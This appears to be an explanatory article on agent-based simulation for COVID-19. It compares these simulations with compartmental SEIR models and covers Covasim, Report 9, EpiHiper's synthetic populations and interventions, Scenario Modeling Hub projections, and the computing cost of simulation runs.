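# Agent-based simulation for COVID-19 forecasting: flexibility, computing cost and repeated runs

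## How an agent-based epidemic model works

An agent-based epidemic model is a computer simulation that represents a population person by person. Each simulated person, or agent, has an age, a household, perhaps a school or workplace, and a state of health that can change daily. Infection passes from one agent to another through contact. Epidemiologists also call these programs individual-based models or microsimulations. Several research groups had built them to plan for pandemic influenza, and in 2020 they used them for COVID-19, when governments wanted to know what closing schools or quarantining households would achieve.

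### Counting people by compartment

Most epidemic modelling is simpler than that. A compartmental model tracks only how many people are in each state of the disease. In the common SEIR version there are four states: susceptible (S), exposed (E, meaning infected but not yet infectious), infectious (I) and removed (R, meaning recovered or dead). The simpler of the two models in *Measuring the impact of suspending Umrah, a global mass gathering*, a study of the pilgrimage to Mecca, has the standard form:

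```
dS/dt = −β S I / N
dE/dt =  β S I / N − σ E
dI/dt =  σ E − γ I
dR/dt =  γ I
```

Here N is the whole population, so S + E + I + R = N. People spend an average of 1/σ days in the exposed state and 1/γ days in the infectious state. The rate β is the number of contacts a person has each day multiplied by the chance that one contact with an infectious person transmits the virus. Dividing β by γ gives the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people one case infects when everybody else is susceptible. With 20 contacts a day, a 1.6% chance of transmission per contact and eight infectious days, R0 is 20 × 0.016 × 8, or about 2.6.

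The term S I / N reflects the assumption that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, so the chance that any given contact is infectious is I/N. *Network topological determinants of pathogen spread* describes a literal version of this process, in which every susceptible person draws one person at random from the entire population at each time step and may catch the disease if that person is infected. There are no families in this model, so a child is as likely to meet a stranger from the far side of the country as her own brother. Modellers call this homogeneous mixing, and *Dynamic calibration with approximate Bayesian computation for a microsimulation of disease spread* points out that it conflicts with the evidence on how people actually meet.

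Modellers can soften the assumption of uniform mixing by splitting the compartments. The Mecca study has a second version with a stratified population, because pilgrims and residents mix differently, but mixing within each group is still uniform. The equations also need large numbers of people. *A new formulation of compartmental epidemic modelling* states that they should describe an epidemic well when every compartment contains many people who are alike and fully mixed. With three infectious people in a town, the equations will produce fractions of a case and steady growth, while the real outbreak may die out.

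### What makes a model agent-based

An agent-based model keeps a separate record for each individual and calculates infection between specific individuals through their contacts. The contact network records who can infect whom, with people as nodes and contacts as edges. Definitions differ in emphasis. *Calibration verification for stochastic agent-based disease spread models* stresses that each agent has its own characteristics and rules of behaviour, while the Institute for Disease Modeling's *Glossary* stresses the tracking of individuals and allows one agent to represent several real people. SEIR states do not distinguish agent-based models from compartmental ones, since both can classify people as susceptible, exposed, infectious or removed.

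A model can include randomness or geography without being agent-based. A stochastic compartmental model replaces the smooth flows of the equations with random draws. If 1,000 susceptible people each face a 1% risk today, the program draws the number of new infections from a binomial distribution with a mean of 10 and moves that many people from the susceptible compartment (S) to the exposed compartment (E). It might move seven or fourteen, but it doesn't track which individuals were infected. A metapopulation model keeps a set of compartments for each city or region and lets travel carry infection between them. It can track how many people in Leeds are infectious, but not which households they live in.

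Branching-process models come closer to representing individuals. Each infected person produces a random number of further infections, and each newly infected person does the same. The basic form doesn't track people who haven't caught the disease. This omission is harmless in the first weeks of an outbreak, when the number of susceptible people is practically unlimited, but it becomes a serious error once immunity starts to slow the spread.

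Agent-based and compartmental models overlap. In epiworld, another agent-based simulator, agents can meet through a fixed network, or the program can draw their contacts at random from groups. As epiworld's *sampling contacts* explains, the random method uses a table of how many people in one group a member of another meets per day. It still stores individuals but behaves much like a compartmental model with the same groups. If the agents are identical and meet at random across the whole population, an agent-based model amounts to solving the SEIR equations with some noise added, using more computation. *The relationship between compartment models and their stochastic counterparts* studies pairs of this kind. The reason to track individuals must therefore be that they differ and keep meeting the same people.

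### One simulated day in Covasim

Covasim, short for COVID-19 Agent-based Simulator, is a useful example because its code is public and its rules are short. The Institute for Disease Modeling, a research group in Washington State, led its development. The program first creates the agents. In the fuller versions, these are a synthetic population, meaning artificial people and households whose statistics match census and survey data. The program then connects the agents in household, school, workplace and community layers, infects a few of them, and runs the simulation, by default one day at a time.

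The Institute for Disease Modeling's source code starts each simulated day by updating every agent's state of health. Agents become infectious, develop symptoms, recover or die after delays that vary from agent to agent. The time from exposure to infectiousness follows a log-normal distribution with a mean of 4.6 days, and any symptoms appear about 1.1 days later on average. Age affects the chance that an illness becomes severe. The program also updates any contacts that change daily, checks whether severe cases outnumber hospital beds, and may infect a few random agents to represent people who caught the virus elsewhere.

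In Covasim, an intervention is a piece of code that can alter anything in the simulation. To close the schools, the user sets transmission in the school layer to zero or deletes the layer's edges. A testing programme picks agents to test. Those who test positive isolate, which by default cuts their transmission by 70% at home and 90% elsewhere.

The program then simulates transmission. It goes through the layers one at a time and finds every pair of contacts in which one agent is infectious and the other susceptible. For each pair, it computes the probability of infection, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and infects the susceptible agent if the number is below that probability. This is "the heaviest step of the model", according to a comment in the Institute for Disease Modeling's code. Finally, the program records the day's totals, such as new infections and the number of people in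 each state, and moves the date forward.

Some simulators use a different order. The daily cycle in epiworld's *simulation steps* updates the agents first and then runs events such as interventions, so a measure that starts on Tuesday first affects infections on Wednesday. This one-day difference hardly matters for a two-month lockdown, but it can matter for contact tracing, which helps only if it reaches people before they infect others.

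### The chance of escaping infection

Covasim's default probabilities of transmission are roughly 0.050 per infectious contact per day in the household, 0.010 at work or school and 0.005 in the community. Because the program makes a separate random draw for each infectious contact, a susceptible agent gets through the day only by escaping every one of them. The chances of escape therefore multiply:

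```
P(escape) = (1 − β₁) × (1 − β₂) × … × (1 − βₙ)
```

where βᵢ is the probability of transmission from infectious contact number i. (This is a probability for a single contact, unlike the β of the SEIR equations, which is a daily rate over all contacts.) Contacts who are not infectious drop out, since each contributes a factor of 1.

An office worker who has not yet had the virus has six infectious contacts today: one at home, two at work and three in the community. The daily chance of infection from each contact is 5% at home, 1% at work and 0.5% in the community. Her chance of avoiding infection today is 0.950 × 0.990² × 0.995³ = 0.917, so her chance of infection is 8.3%. Adding the six probabilities gives 8.5%, which is close, but addition greatly overstates the risk when the total is large. Thirty contacts at 5% each add up to 150%, while the actual chance of infection is 79%. If the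 original six contacts stayed equally infectious for five days, her chance of catching the virus would be about 35%.

Most of her risk on that first day comes from one person at home. If that person tests positive and isolates, the household probability falls from 0.050 to 0.015, and her total risk for the day drops from 8.3% to 4.9%. Agent-based models usually represent an intervention this way, by changing one factor in a person's product and repeating such changes across the population.

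The full calculation multiplies the basic probability for each pair by the infectious agent's viral load and the other agent's susceptibility, which depends on age and immunity. Viral load is twice as high early in the infectious period as later, and it differs greatly between people, so a few agents are far more infectious than average. A household contact is ten times as likely to transmit the virus as a community contact, but agents have about 20 community contacts a day, and each of the two layers produces around 30% of all infections with the default settings and no interventions.

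The office worker has an 8.3% risk of catching the virus that day, and the model uses random numbers to determine whether she does.

### Runs, seeds and forecasts

A *run* is one execution of the simulation with one set of parameter values and one *random seed*, the number that starts the random number generator and so fixes all the chance events. Two Covasim runs with the same parameters and seed give identical results, except in a faster parallel mode that doesn't guarantee this because the random numbers no longer arrive in a fixed order. A *replicate* is a further run with the same parameter values and a different seed. For example, *Impacts of observation frequency on proximity contact data and modeled transmission dynamics* used each person in the population in turn as the first case, with 30 runs per person, each with its own seed. The spread of outcomes across replicates is *stochastic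 uncertainty*. *Parameter uncertainty* is the spread that comes from not knowing the right parameter values, and running more replicates doesn't reduce it.

*Calibration* means finding the parameter values whose simulated epidemics match the observed data. Covasim's default transmission probability for a randomly mixed population is 0.016 per contact, which came from calibration to Washington and Oregon. This is too low for New York City or Lombardy, so users modeling those places have to fit their own value.

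A *forecast* predicts what will be observed, usually one to four weeks ahead. A *scenario projection* calculates what would happen if stated assumptions held, often over many months. A forecast of 500 hospital admissions next week is wrong if 900 people are admitted. A projection that assumes a city keeps its schools open is much harder to test, because if the city closes them, a mismatch with actual admissions doesn't show that the projection was wrong.

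### From influenza planning to Report 9

Few groups had time to write an agent-based model from scratch in early 2020, so modellers working on the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore and the United States adapted influenza models. The best known came from Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London, which had been developing its code since about 2005. The code later became public as CovidSim.

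*Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 16 March 2020) kept the basic structure of the influenza model. Simulated individuals lived in areas that followed real population density, and they met others at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. The team mostly changed the disease parameters. They used an incubation period of 5.1 days, an average of 6.5 days between a person being infected and infecting someone else, and an R0 of 2.4, with alternatives from 2.0 to 2.6. They let infection enter each country from early January and adjusted the amount entering until the model reproduced the number of deaths up to 14 March.

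The team reused some of the influenza model's assumptions as well as its structure. For example, they set contacts in schools at double the level elsewhere because that reproduced how often children had caught influenza in past pandemics. The estimated effect of closing schools depended on this assumption, but nobody yet knew whether children would spread the new virus in the same way.

Ferguson and colleagues used the model to test which measures, alone or combined, could keep the epidemic within hospital capacity. They examined five: isolating cases at home, quarantining their households, social distancing for people over 70, social distancing for everyone, and closing schools and universities. The model represented each measure as a set of changes to people's contacts. For household quarantine, for example, they assumed that half of households would comply. In those households, everyone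 stayed home for 14 days after one member fell ill, contacts within the home doubled, and contacts in the community fell by 75%.

They grouped the combinations under two strategies. Mitigation would slow the epidemic without stopping it, and suppression would push the reproduction number below 1 so that cases fell. The best mitigation package halved deaths and cut peak demand for critical care by two-thirds, but that peak was still eight times Great Britain's capacity. The team concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy and wrote that their results had already informed policy in the UK and other countries.

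The most famous numbers in *Report 9* are 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. They assume no control measures and no spontaneous change in how people behaved, a case the team described as unlikely. The report uses the word "predict" freely, but its estimate that critical care beds could run out by the second week of April also applies only to an uncontrolled epidemic.

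The report gives a separate death toll for each scenario instead of a single expected toll. For Great Britain over two years, the totals range from 5,600, with an R0 of 2.0 and all the suppression measures introduced early, to 550,000, with an R0 of 2.6 and no measures. Most of this nearly hundredfold difference comes from the choice of policy. A short-term forecaster has to guess which policy a government will adopt and how far people will follow it. Ferguson and colleagues left the policy open because the report was meant to help governments choose one.

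## What modelling individuals makes possible

Modellers usually choose an agent-based model over a simpler one for its flexibility. A flexible model can represent many differences between people, such as age, job or past infections, and lets users add new policies without rebuilding the program. UVA-EpiHiper, from the University of Virginia's Biocomplexity Institute, is unusually flexible in both ways. It was the only agent-based model of the whole country in the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, a consortium formed in late 2020 whose teams each project the same what-if scenarios for policymakers. Chen, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Role of heterogeneity* how they built the model and what it produced in one round of the Hub's work.

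### From census tables to contacts

An agent-based model needs a contact network, but no country keeps a record of who meets whom. The Virginia team inferred the network from surveys, starting with households. The US census gives totals for each neighbourhood, such as how many households have one member and how many have a head over 65, but not how many households fall into each combination of the two. A separate census file holds complete, anonymised records for a sample of households, but only for much larger areas. Iterative proportional fitting combines these sources by scaling the rows of a table from the sample to match the neighbourhood's totals, then the columns, and repeating until both match.

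A neighbourhood might have 100 households, of which 50 have a single member and 50 have a head over 65. Those totals alone would allow anywhere from 0 to 50 over-65s living alone. In a sample of 100 households from the wider area, 20 older heads might live alone and 10 with others, while 20 younger heads live alone and 50 with others. Adjusting these counts to match the neighbourhood's totals gives about 35 older people living alone, and the modellers can then fill the neighbourhood with sample households in those proportions.

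Each synthetic person next receives a daily schedule. The team matched people to the National Household Travel Survey and the American Time Use Survey by their demographic characteristics so that, for example, a retired widow doesn't get a teenager's schedule. Every activity has a type (work, school, shopping and so on), a start time and a duration. The program then assigns each activity a place. It uses commuting statistics to help choose the area a worker travels to, and takes the places themselves from datasets of buildings, businesses and schools.

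In the last step, the program creates contacts by randomly linking people who are in the same place at the same time. It doesn't link everyone present, because that would give each worker in a 1,000-person building 999 contacts. The team calibrated the linking rates to data from wearable proximity sensors and from surveys in which people listed their contacts. For each contact, the program records the duration, the location and what both people were doing there.

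The number of contacts per person in each state follows from the households, schedules and places in the model, and the team did not set it. State averages range from about 28 to 47. The average person has 31 contacts in Massachusetts and 40 in Michigan, but Michigan's contacts are shorter on average, so the total hours of contact are almost equal, at 102 and 103.

Other groups now build populations of this kind. *Epicast 2.0* (2025), another model of the entire United States, has about 324 million agents with 25 attributes each, including income, industry and school grade. *Synthetic populations for epidemic, demographic and mobility modeling* (Torre, Artigues and colleagues, 2026) uses public census data to build populations for Spain, France and Italy in a common format. Each agent has a home and a main daytime location, and those who work or study also have a schedule.

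### Policies as edits to people and edges

In EpiHiper, the risk that an infectious person P′ poses to a susceptible person P is a product, which the developers call the propensity. Leaving out one weight that is normally 1, it is:

```
ρ = T × τ × w × α × s(P) × i(P′)
```

T is how long the contact lasts, τ is the transmissibility of the virus, and w is a weight for that edge. The switch α is 1 if the contact takes place and 0 if it doesn't. The last two factors are P's susceptibility and P′'s infectivity, which depend on each person's traits and state of health. As in Covasim, a policy changes one of these factors for some people or some edges.

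Every intervention consists of a trigger, a target and a set of operations. Chen, Hoops and colleagues give the example of a school closure in *EpiHiper*, a 2022 manuscript about the software. The trigger is at least 10% of the population being infectious, and the target is every edge on which either person is at school. The operations set α to 0 today and back to 1 tomorrow. If at least 10% are still infectious tomorrow, the closure runs again and overrides the reopening. Schools therefore stay shut until fewer than 10% of people are infectious, and the user doesn't need to keep a list of edges to restore.

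Their second example, a vaccine, changes the simulated people instead. On day 5 the program offers it to everyone aged 60 or over, and 90% accept. Two days later the program multiplies the susceptibility and infectivity of those who accepted by 0.2. The propensity for transmission between two vaccinated people therefore falls to 4% (0.2 × 0.2) of its former value.

Many pandemic policies fit one of these two patterns. In the published version of the manuscript, in *Epihiper*, Chen, Hoops and colleagues (2024) list the settings for the hub's twelfth round, on the Omicron variant. They lowered the infectivity of the 25% of people who took precautions such as wearing masks. For the 15% who cut back on shopping and other non-essential outings, they removed the contacts from those outings. The labels on the edges can have unexpected effects. Because a teacher's activity at school counts as work,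 school staff still meet each other when the model closes the schools.

More detailed attributes let a model simulate more specific policies. Pillai, Toh and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-based modeling of the COVID-19 pandemic in Florida*, gave each of the state's 2.3 million workplaces an industry code. They then marked by hand which industries the governor's executive order had treated as essential, so that the model could close the others. They suggest that such a model could also compare limits on restaurants' capacity with limits on their opening hours.

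Contact tracing is much harder to express than a school closure because its targets depend on who has just tested positive and whom they have met. EpiHiper must find the confirmed cases, follow their edges to their close contacts, select the contacts who will comply, and switch off their edges outside the home for 15 days. According to Chen, Bhattacharya and colleagues, closing schools takes one set of edges, while tracing takes four sets of people, five sets of edges and five operations to combine them. Tracing the contacts of contacts takes seven sets of people, seven sets of edges and eight operations. Tracing also makes each run noticeably slower. An ordinary compartmental model has no edges to follow, so its users can only assume that tracing removes some fraction of infectious people early.

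Once a model includes contact tracing, it also matters whether a distancing policy reduces the number of contacts or the chance of infection per contact. Suppose each infectious person meets the same 20 people every day and has a 1% chance of infecting each of them. Closing offices might halve the contacts to 10, while masks might halve the chance of infection to 0.5%. Each case then causes about 0.1 infections a day under either policy, and the two epidemics look almost the same. But after eight days, tracers who reach every contact of a case have to quarantine 10 people under the first policy and 20 under the second, and about 0.8 of them are infected in both cases. If tracers can make only 1,000 calls a day, they can handle 100 cases under the first policy and 50 under the second.

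Programs differ in how much work a new feature takes. Covasim's users can write their own interventions in Python. EpiHiper reads its disease model and interventions from text files, and Chen, Hoops and colleagues report that they added vaccines, boosters and waning immunity without changing the source code. The Florida group had to rewrite their code, starting from a dengue model and removing the mosquitoes. When the more infectious alpha variant arrived, they gradually raised the transmission risk for everyone. This reproduced the alpha wave, but only because they had put it in by hand. Later they recorded a variant for each infection and passed it on to the people infected next, and the faster-spreading variants then displaced the slower ones without further adjustment.

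### Counting compartments

The standard argument for tracking individuals is that a compartmental model needs a compartment for every combination of characteristics it distinguishes, so each new characteristic multiplies the total. For example, a model might have five age groups, four vaccine states (none, one dose, two doses, booster) and five current disease states (uninfected, exposed, infectious without symptoms, infectious with symptoms, in hospital). If it also distinguishes which of four variants people have caught, there are 2⁴, or 16, possible infection histories, and the model needs 5 × 4 × 5 × 16 = 1,600 compartments.

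```
5 × 4 × 16 × 5 = 1,600 compartments
```

Splitting Florida into its 67 counties raises the number to 107,200. An agent-based model stores the same information as five attributes per agent: age group, vaccine state, list of past infections, disease state and county. Adding the county required one more entry in each agent's record.

Modelling individuals takes more computer memory than using compartments. Five attributes for each of Florida's 20.5 million people come to more than 100 million entries, roughly a thousand times the number of compartments. But specifying the compartmental model becomes unmanageable. Five age groups in 67 counties make 335 groups, with over 112,000 contact rates between them, and someone has to supply a value or a rule for each. The compartments would also hold only about 190 Floridians on average, and many would hold none, which is too few for the equations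 to work well.

Agent-based models don't escape the multiplication automatically. EpiHiper records age group, vaccination and variant as part of a person's health state, and its list of states grew with each stage of the pandemic. Chen, Bhattacharya and colleagues give these figures:

| Version | What the team added | Health states | Possible transmissions between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infection without symptoms, severe outcomes | 13 | 6 |
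| 2 | Age groups | 90 | 225 |
| 3 | Vaccines | 105 | 300 |
| 4 | Several variants | 140 | 600 |
| 5 | Waning immunity and immune escape | 170 | 975 |

This list resembles a set of compartments, but it describes what can happen to one person, so it doesn't have to be repeated for each county, household or job. The Florida model fits the argument more closely because it stores each agent's complete infection history.

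### What compartmental models can approximate

Compartmental modellers don't have to build all 107,200 compartments. They leave out the combinations that matter least and average over others. *Scenario Modeling Methods*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes a compartmental model that includes nearly everything in the example above: age, infection history, vaccination history, waning immunity and variants.

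Tracking immunity as a level for the whole population takes less computing. *Scenario projections for the spread of SARS-CoV-2* (Bi, Bouchnita and colleagues, 2022) did this for the United States and Texas when the Omicron subvariants BA.4 and BA.5 had taken over. *Equitable bivalent booster allocation strategies against emerging SARS-CoV-2 variants in US cities*, a study of El Paso County in Texas, also starts from aggregate levels. In its model, the protection from a past infection against reinfection halves every eight months, and the protection from a booster halves every three. The study ignores immunity in people who had only the first course of vaccine, on the grounds that it was very low by then.

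Population averages don't show how characteristics combine in individuals. If 60% of a population has had the virus and 60% has had the vaccine, the share with neither could be anywhere from 0 to 40%. Averages also don't show how a person's immunity relates to that of the people around her. For example, a model that stores only the 50% average can't distinguish between two towns of four-person households where half the residents are immune. In one town, every household has two immune members, so a newly infected person has one susceptible housemate. In the other, half the households are entirely immune and half have no immunity, so a newly infected person has three.

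EpiHiper could store that difference, but its starting data didn't contain it. The team assigned past infections at random within each county and age group, and vaccinations at random within each state and age group. Immunity was therefore not clustered by household at the start, and clusters could form only as the simulated epidemic spread. Chen, Bhattacharya and colleagues list as future work a starting state that accounts for people's positions in the network.

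The developers of these models concede that simpler ones are often enough. Pillai and colleagues think simple models are more appropriate early in a crisis, when there is little evidence and the question is whether to lock down at all. Their own first COVID-19 models took minutes to deploy. Chen, Hoops and colleagues accept that many studies don't need EpiHiper's scale, but argue that researchers can use a detailed model to find out how far it is safe to simplify. The software framework *MEmilio* makes it easier to compare detailed models with simpler ones, because it runs compartmental, metapopulation and agent-based models within one architecture.

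An agent-based model is most useful when someone asks a new question after the model has been built. If an official wants results by county and age, a team with an agent-based model can often get them by sorting the output it already has. A team whose compartmental model lacks those divisions has to add them and fit the model again.

### Four scenarios for 2022

Round 13 of the hub, in March 2022, dealt with fading immunity and a possible new variant over the following year. It combined two assumptions about each:

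- Scenario A had slow waning and no new variant.
- Scenario B had slow waning and a new variant, X.
- Scenario C had fast waning and no new variant.
- Scenario D had fast waning and variant X.

With slow waning, people moved to a partially immune state after a median of 10 months and lost 40% of their protection. With fast waning, they moved after 4 months and lost 60%. Variant X was as transmissible and as severe as the existing variants, but people immune to those had a 30% higher risk of catching it.

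*A Note on Scenario Modeling Hub Round 14 (July 19, 2022)* (COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, 2022), which also covers round 13, gives the teams' combined projections of further US deaths by March 2023. These ranged from 95,800 in scenario A (95% interval 9,000 to 324,000) to 211,000 in scenario D (52,000 to 466,000), and the intervals overlapped heavily. In *Round 13*, Lessler (2022) presented that round to the US Food and Drug Administration's vaccine advisory committee in June 2022.

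EpiHiper's contribution showed differences between states that a national total can obscure. The team ran 50 replicates and averaged the results for each state. In Maryland, how fast immunity waned made almost no difference to total infections, but variant X made a large difference. In Vermont it was the other way round. In other states, both factors mattered or neither did.

To find out why, Chen, Bhattacharya and colleagues sorted the states into these four classes and fitted a decision tree, a method that repeatedly splits cases by whichever characteristic best separates the classes. The candidate predictors were average age, household size, hours of contact, initial immunity and vaccine uptake. Household size, hours of contact and initial immunity were the best predictors. The first two come from the synthetic population, and a compartmental model without households could not represent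 them directly.

However, this finding is about the model, and it doesn't show that household size had the same effect on real infections in Vermont. The tree uses the simulation's inputs to explain differences between simulated states. It was fitted to about 50 states, and the paper says only that it explains the differences in part.

The individual records also let the team trace who infected whom. In both Kansas and Massachusetts, children made up about 25% of the population and 40% of infections, and infections passed most often from one child to another, mainly at school or at home. The team attributes this to the simulated children starting with less immunity than adults and having more contacts than the elderly.

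Geography also affected how closely county epidemics followed the state's. The three largest counties in Massachusetts lie close together around Boston, and their epidemics generally followed the state's. The largest counties in Kansas are far apart, and their curves diverged widely in some runs with variant X because chance determined where the variant arrived. Virginia's health districts followed similar trends, but the team warn that this may be partly because they left out the local vaccination data they had for Virginia in order to treat all states alike.

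### The price of detail

All these attributes need data, and the sources are uneven even in rich countries. Torre and colleagues took working hours in Spain from a national time-use survey, but for Italy they had to combine opening hours from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-made map, with schedules in trade-union agreements. Their synthetic population for Spain is 0.04% too small, while the one for France is 2.5% too small, a shortfall of about 1.6 million people. Such checks can confirm the number of people of a given age, but not whom those people meet.

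Modellers rely heavily on surveys for contact data, and people may misjudge their own contacts. Nobody can measure the resulting error in a real population, because the true contacts are unknown. *Simulating the impact of perception bias on social contact surveys* (2025) instead treats a synthetic population of New Mexico as the truth and compares epidemics simulated from its true contact rates with epidemics simulated from biased reports.

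EpiHiper's network is also simplified. It repeats one typical weekday, so a shopper meets the same strangers every day, and it leaves out ventilation and infections on public transport.

Behaviour is harder still to model, because it changes during the epidemic. Pillai and colleagues gave every household a tolerance for risk and compared it with a level of public caution that varied over time. When caution exceeded a household's tolerance, its members avoided risky businesses and stopped seeing households with a higher tolerance. At first the team took the level of caution from mobile-phone movement data. This explained the epidemic only until the summer of 2020, perhaps because people then began going out again but wore masks or stayed outdoors. The team then chose the level of caution that made the model match reported cases at each point in time. They acknowledge that these values are,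 in some sense, what the rest of the model left unexplained.

*Simulating nationwide coupled disease and fear spread in an agent-based model* (2025) lets fear spread between the 322 million agents in the EpiCast model. The baseline version relied on fixed responses and on measures that the user entered. The new version can generate changes in behaviour itself, but it requires an estimate of how contagious fear is.

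Every such addition brings more parameters, and total case counts can't determine them all. Pillai and colleagues found that their COVID-19 model had more free parameters than the dengue model it came from, and fewer useful measurements for setting them. Suppose each case causes 1.2 further infections. One version of a model has 0.6 of these at school and 0.6 at work, while a second has 0.3 at school and 0.9 at work. Both can produce nearly the same curve of total cases. If the government closes the schools, the first version leaves 0.6 infections per case and the second leaves 0.9. After five rounds of transmission, new infections have fallen by 92% in the first version and 41% in the second.

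Data broken down by age can help separate the two, since an epidemic driven by schools should infect more children. Pillai and colleagues first assumed that the virus spreads equally easily in every type of place, then relaxed that assumption to match death rates and antibody surveys by age. For a long time, there were no such data for other attributes. EpiHiper's agents had a race and ethnicity from the start, but the team didn't model racial disparities for the hub until a later round, when they had figures by race and ethnicity for California and North Carolina.

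## What one simulation run costs

An agent-based model needs much more computing than a compartmental model because it repeats its calculations for every person and contact on every simulated day. The size of the difference depends on the program. Covasim can simulate 100,000 people for 100 days in under two seconds on a laptop, while another model has taken many hours of processor time to simulate ten weeks of an epidemic in Chicago.

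### Agents, contacts and days

Most of the computing time for a run is roughly a product of four numbers:

```
computing time ≈ c × N × k × D  +  interventions  +  output  +  start-up
```

N is the number of agents, k is the number of contacts per agent per day, D is the number of days, and c is the time the computer takes to process one contact. A model that advances by the hour takes 24 steps per day and repeats at least some of the work at each step.

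Kitson, Costello and colleagues built Loimos, a simulator for supercomputers, which they describe in *Pandemics in silico*. Their synthetic California has 35.5 million people and about 956 million interactions a day, or about 27 per resident. A 200-day run therefore processes about 191 billion interactions.

An SEIR model of California updates four numbers per simulated day, so a 200-day run takes 800 updates. A run for Arkansas or China would also take 800, because the number of updates depends on the number of compartments, not the number of people. Even the Florida model from the previous section, with 107,200 compartments and 112,000 contact rates, needs only a few hundred thousand calculations per simulated day. An agent-based model of Florida with 27 interactions per resident needs about 550 million, roughly a thousand times as many.

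Measurements generally show that the computing resources needed for a run grow in proportion to the population. *High-resolution agent-based modeling of COVID-19 spreading in a small town* (2021) timed its program on populations from 100 to 1,000,000 agents and found the relationship "very broadly linear". Covasim's running time and memory use are also close to linear, with memory at about 1 kilobyte per agent. At that rate, a million agents need about 1 gigabyte, and the 340 million people of the United States would need about 340 gigabytes.

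The number of contacts depends partly on how modellers treat large places. Loimos gives each pair of people in a place a probability of meeting that falls as the place gets bigger. In a 1,000-person office, each worker meets about 27 others, which leaves around 14,000 pairs who can infect each other, compared with 499,500 if everybody met everybody else.

### The extra cost of interventions and output

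Chen and colleagues measured how much interventions add to EpiHiper's running time. They simulated Virginia under eight sets of policies, running each 15 times on machines with 40 cores. They then broke the running time down into interventions, transmission, updates to people's health, synchronization between processors, output and start-up.

Three of the experiments isolate the effect of contact tracing. Experiment V had voluntary home isolation, closed schools, and a temporary stay-at-home order. Experiment VI added tracing of each case's contacts, and experiment VIII also traced the contacts of those contacts. Tracing significantly raised the running time by increasing the time spent on interventions.

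Tracing takes more computing time because the people to trace depend on who has just tested positive, so the program must search for them again every day. If people have 40 contacts each, one confirmed case leads to 40 edges, and tracing a second step can lead to as many as 1,600. By contrast, the demographic details of EpiHiper's agents had little effect on running time in these experiments, because the program used them only at the start.

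The storage and computing time that output takes depend on what the user wants to know. Daily totals take up almost no space, but a record of who infected whom needs an entry for every infection, so an epidemic that infects 14 million Californians produces 14 million entries. The small-town program ran 600 time steps in an average of 28 seconds, and its developers note that collecting less data would make it faster.

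### Published running times compared

Benchmarks differ in population, duration and hardware, so comparing them requires a common unit. A person-day is one person simulated for one day, and a core-second is one processor core working for one second. Covasim simulates about 7 million person-days per core-second on a laptop.

The figures for CityCOVID, Argonne National Laboratory's model of Chicago's 2.7 million residents, need some checking. *ABM-UDE* (Murgai, Utkarsh and colleagues, 2026) reports about 100 CPU-hours (core-hours) for a 70-day run and 129 for a 90-day run, which is the same rate per simulated day.

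The developers' own measurements suggest that a run takes between 13 and 40 core-hours, much less than 100. In *A Population Data-Driven Workflow for COVID-19 Modeling and Learning*, Ozik, Wozniak and colleagues (2021) ran 1,020 simulations of 69 days simultaneously on 256 cores each. The batch finished in 5.9 minutes, so each run took at most 25 core-hours. An earlier batch that also had to read in the input data took 9.4 minutes, or 40 core-hours per run. *Bayesian calibration of stochastic agent based model via random forest* (2024) reports 420,000 core-hours for just over 32,000 runs on the same supercomputer, an average of 13 per run, though those runs may have covered a different number of days.

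The table converts these and other published runs to the common unit. The two older simulations of the entire United States, by EpiCast and EpiSimdemics, come from a comparison by Kitson and colleagues. Hesam, Pijpers and colleagues describe the Dutch model in *Country-Wide Agent-Based Epidemiological Modeling Using 17 Million Individual-Level Microdata*.

| Run | Cores | Waiting time | Core-hours | Person-days per core-second |
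|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covasim, 100,000 people, 100 days | 1 | 1.4 seconds | 0.0004 | 7,000,000 |
| Loimos, California, 200 days | 128 | 4 minutes | 8.6 | 229,000 |
| Loimos, California, 200 days | 4,096 | 42 seconds | 48 | 41,000 |
| Dutch model, 17.4 million people, about 100 days | 192 | under 5 minutes | under 16 | over 30,000 |
| EpiSimdemics, United States, 180 days | 655,360 | 10 seconds | 1,900 | 7,400 |
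| EpiCast, United States, 180 days | 256 | 8 to 12 hours | 2,000 to 3,100 | 4,600 to 6,900 |
| CityCOVID, Chicago, 69 days | 256 | 5.9 minutes | 25 | 2,100 |

Covasim processes about 3,400 times as many person-days per core-second as CityCOVID. The time step accounts for a factor of up to 24, since CityCOVID advances by the hour and Covasim by the day. The remaining factor of about 140 has several causes. CityCOVID's agents travel between 1.2 million places, and the program often has to transfer them between processors. It also logs changes in their health. Covasim stores its agents' contacts as lists, so they don't travel. CityCOVID also ran on a supercomputer whose individual cores were slow compared with those of a good laptop.

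Loimos falls between the two. It advances by the day, but for each day it uses about 165 million visits to determine who was in the same place at the same time. The Dutch model advances by the hour but doesn't simulate individual contacts. It calculates a single probability of infection for each susceptible agent from the mix of people in the municipality, which takes much less computation than going through a list of contacts.

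A high number in the last column doesn't mean a model is better, because a person-day in CityCOVID contains much more detail than one in Covasim. Hardware age also affects the comparison, since EpiCast's run dates from 2006. Kitson and colleagues warn that developers often publish too little about their machines and settings for a fair comparison. Kitson and colleagues' own times exclude loading the data and starting the program.

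### Arrays in place of objects

Much of Covasim's speed comes from how it stores agents. The obvious way to write an agent-based model is to make each agent a separate object, with its own age, state of health and list of contacts, and have the program process them one after another. This is slow in Python, which Covasim is written in, because the computer has to interpret the instructions again for every agent.

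Covasim instead keeps one long array for each attribute. One array holds every agent's age and another holds every agent's susceptibility, so agent number 5,000 is the 5,000th entry in each. Contacts are also stored in arrays, which list the two people in each contact and the strength of their connection. To calculate transmission at work, compiled code goes through the workplace arrays in one pass, multiplying each connection's strength by one person's infectivity and the other's susceptibility. This design made the program more than ten times faster, and about as fast as OpenABM-Covid19, a comparable model written in the much faster language C, but it also made the code harder for its developers to work with.

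The method performs many multiplications by zero because the program processes the edges of uninfected agents, whose infectivity is zero. Simulating a day with ten infections therefore takes as long as simulating a day with ten thousand.

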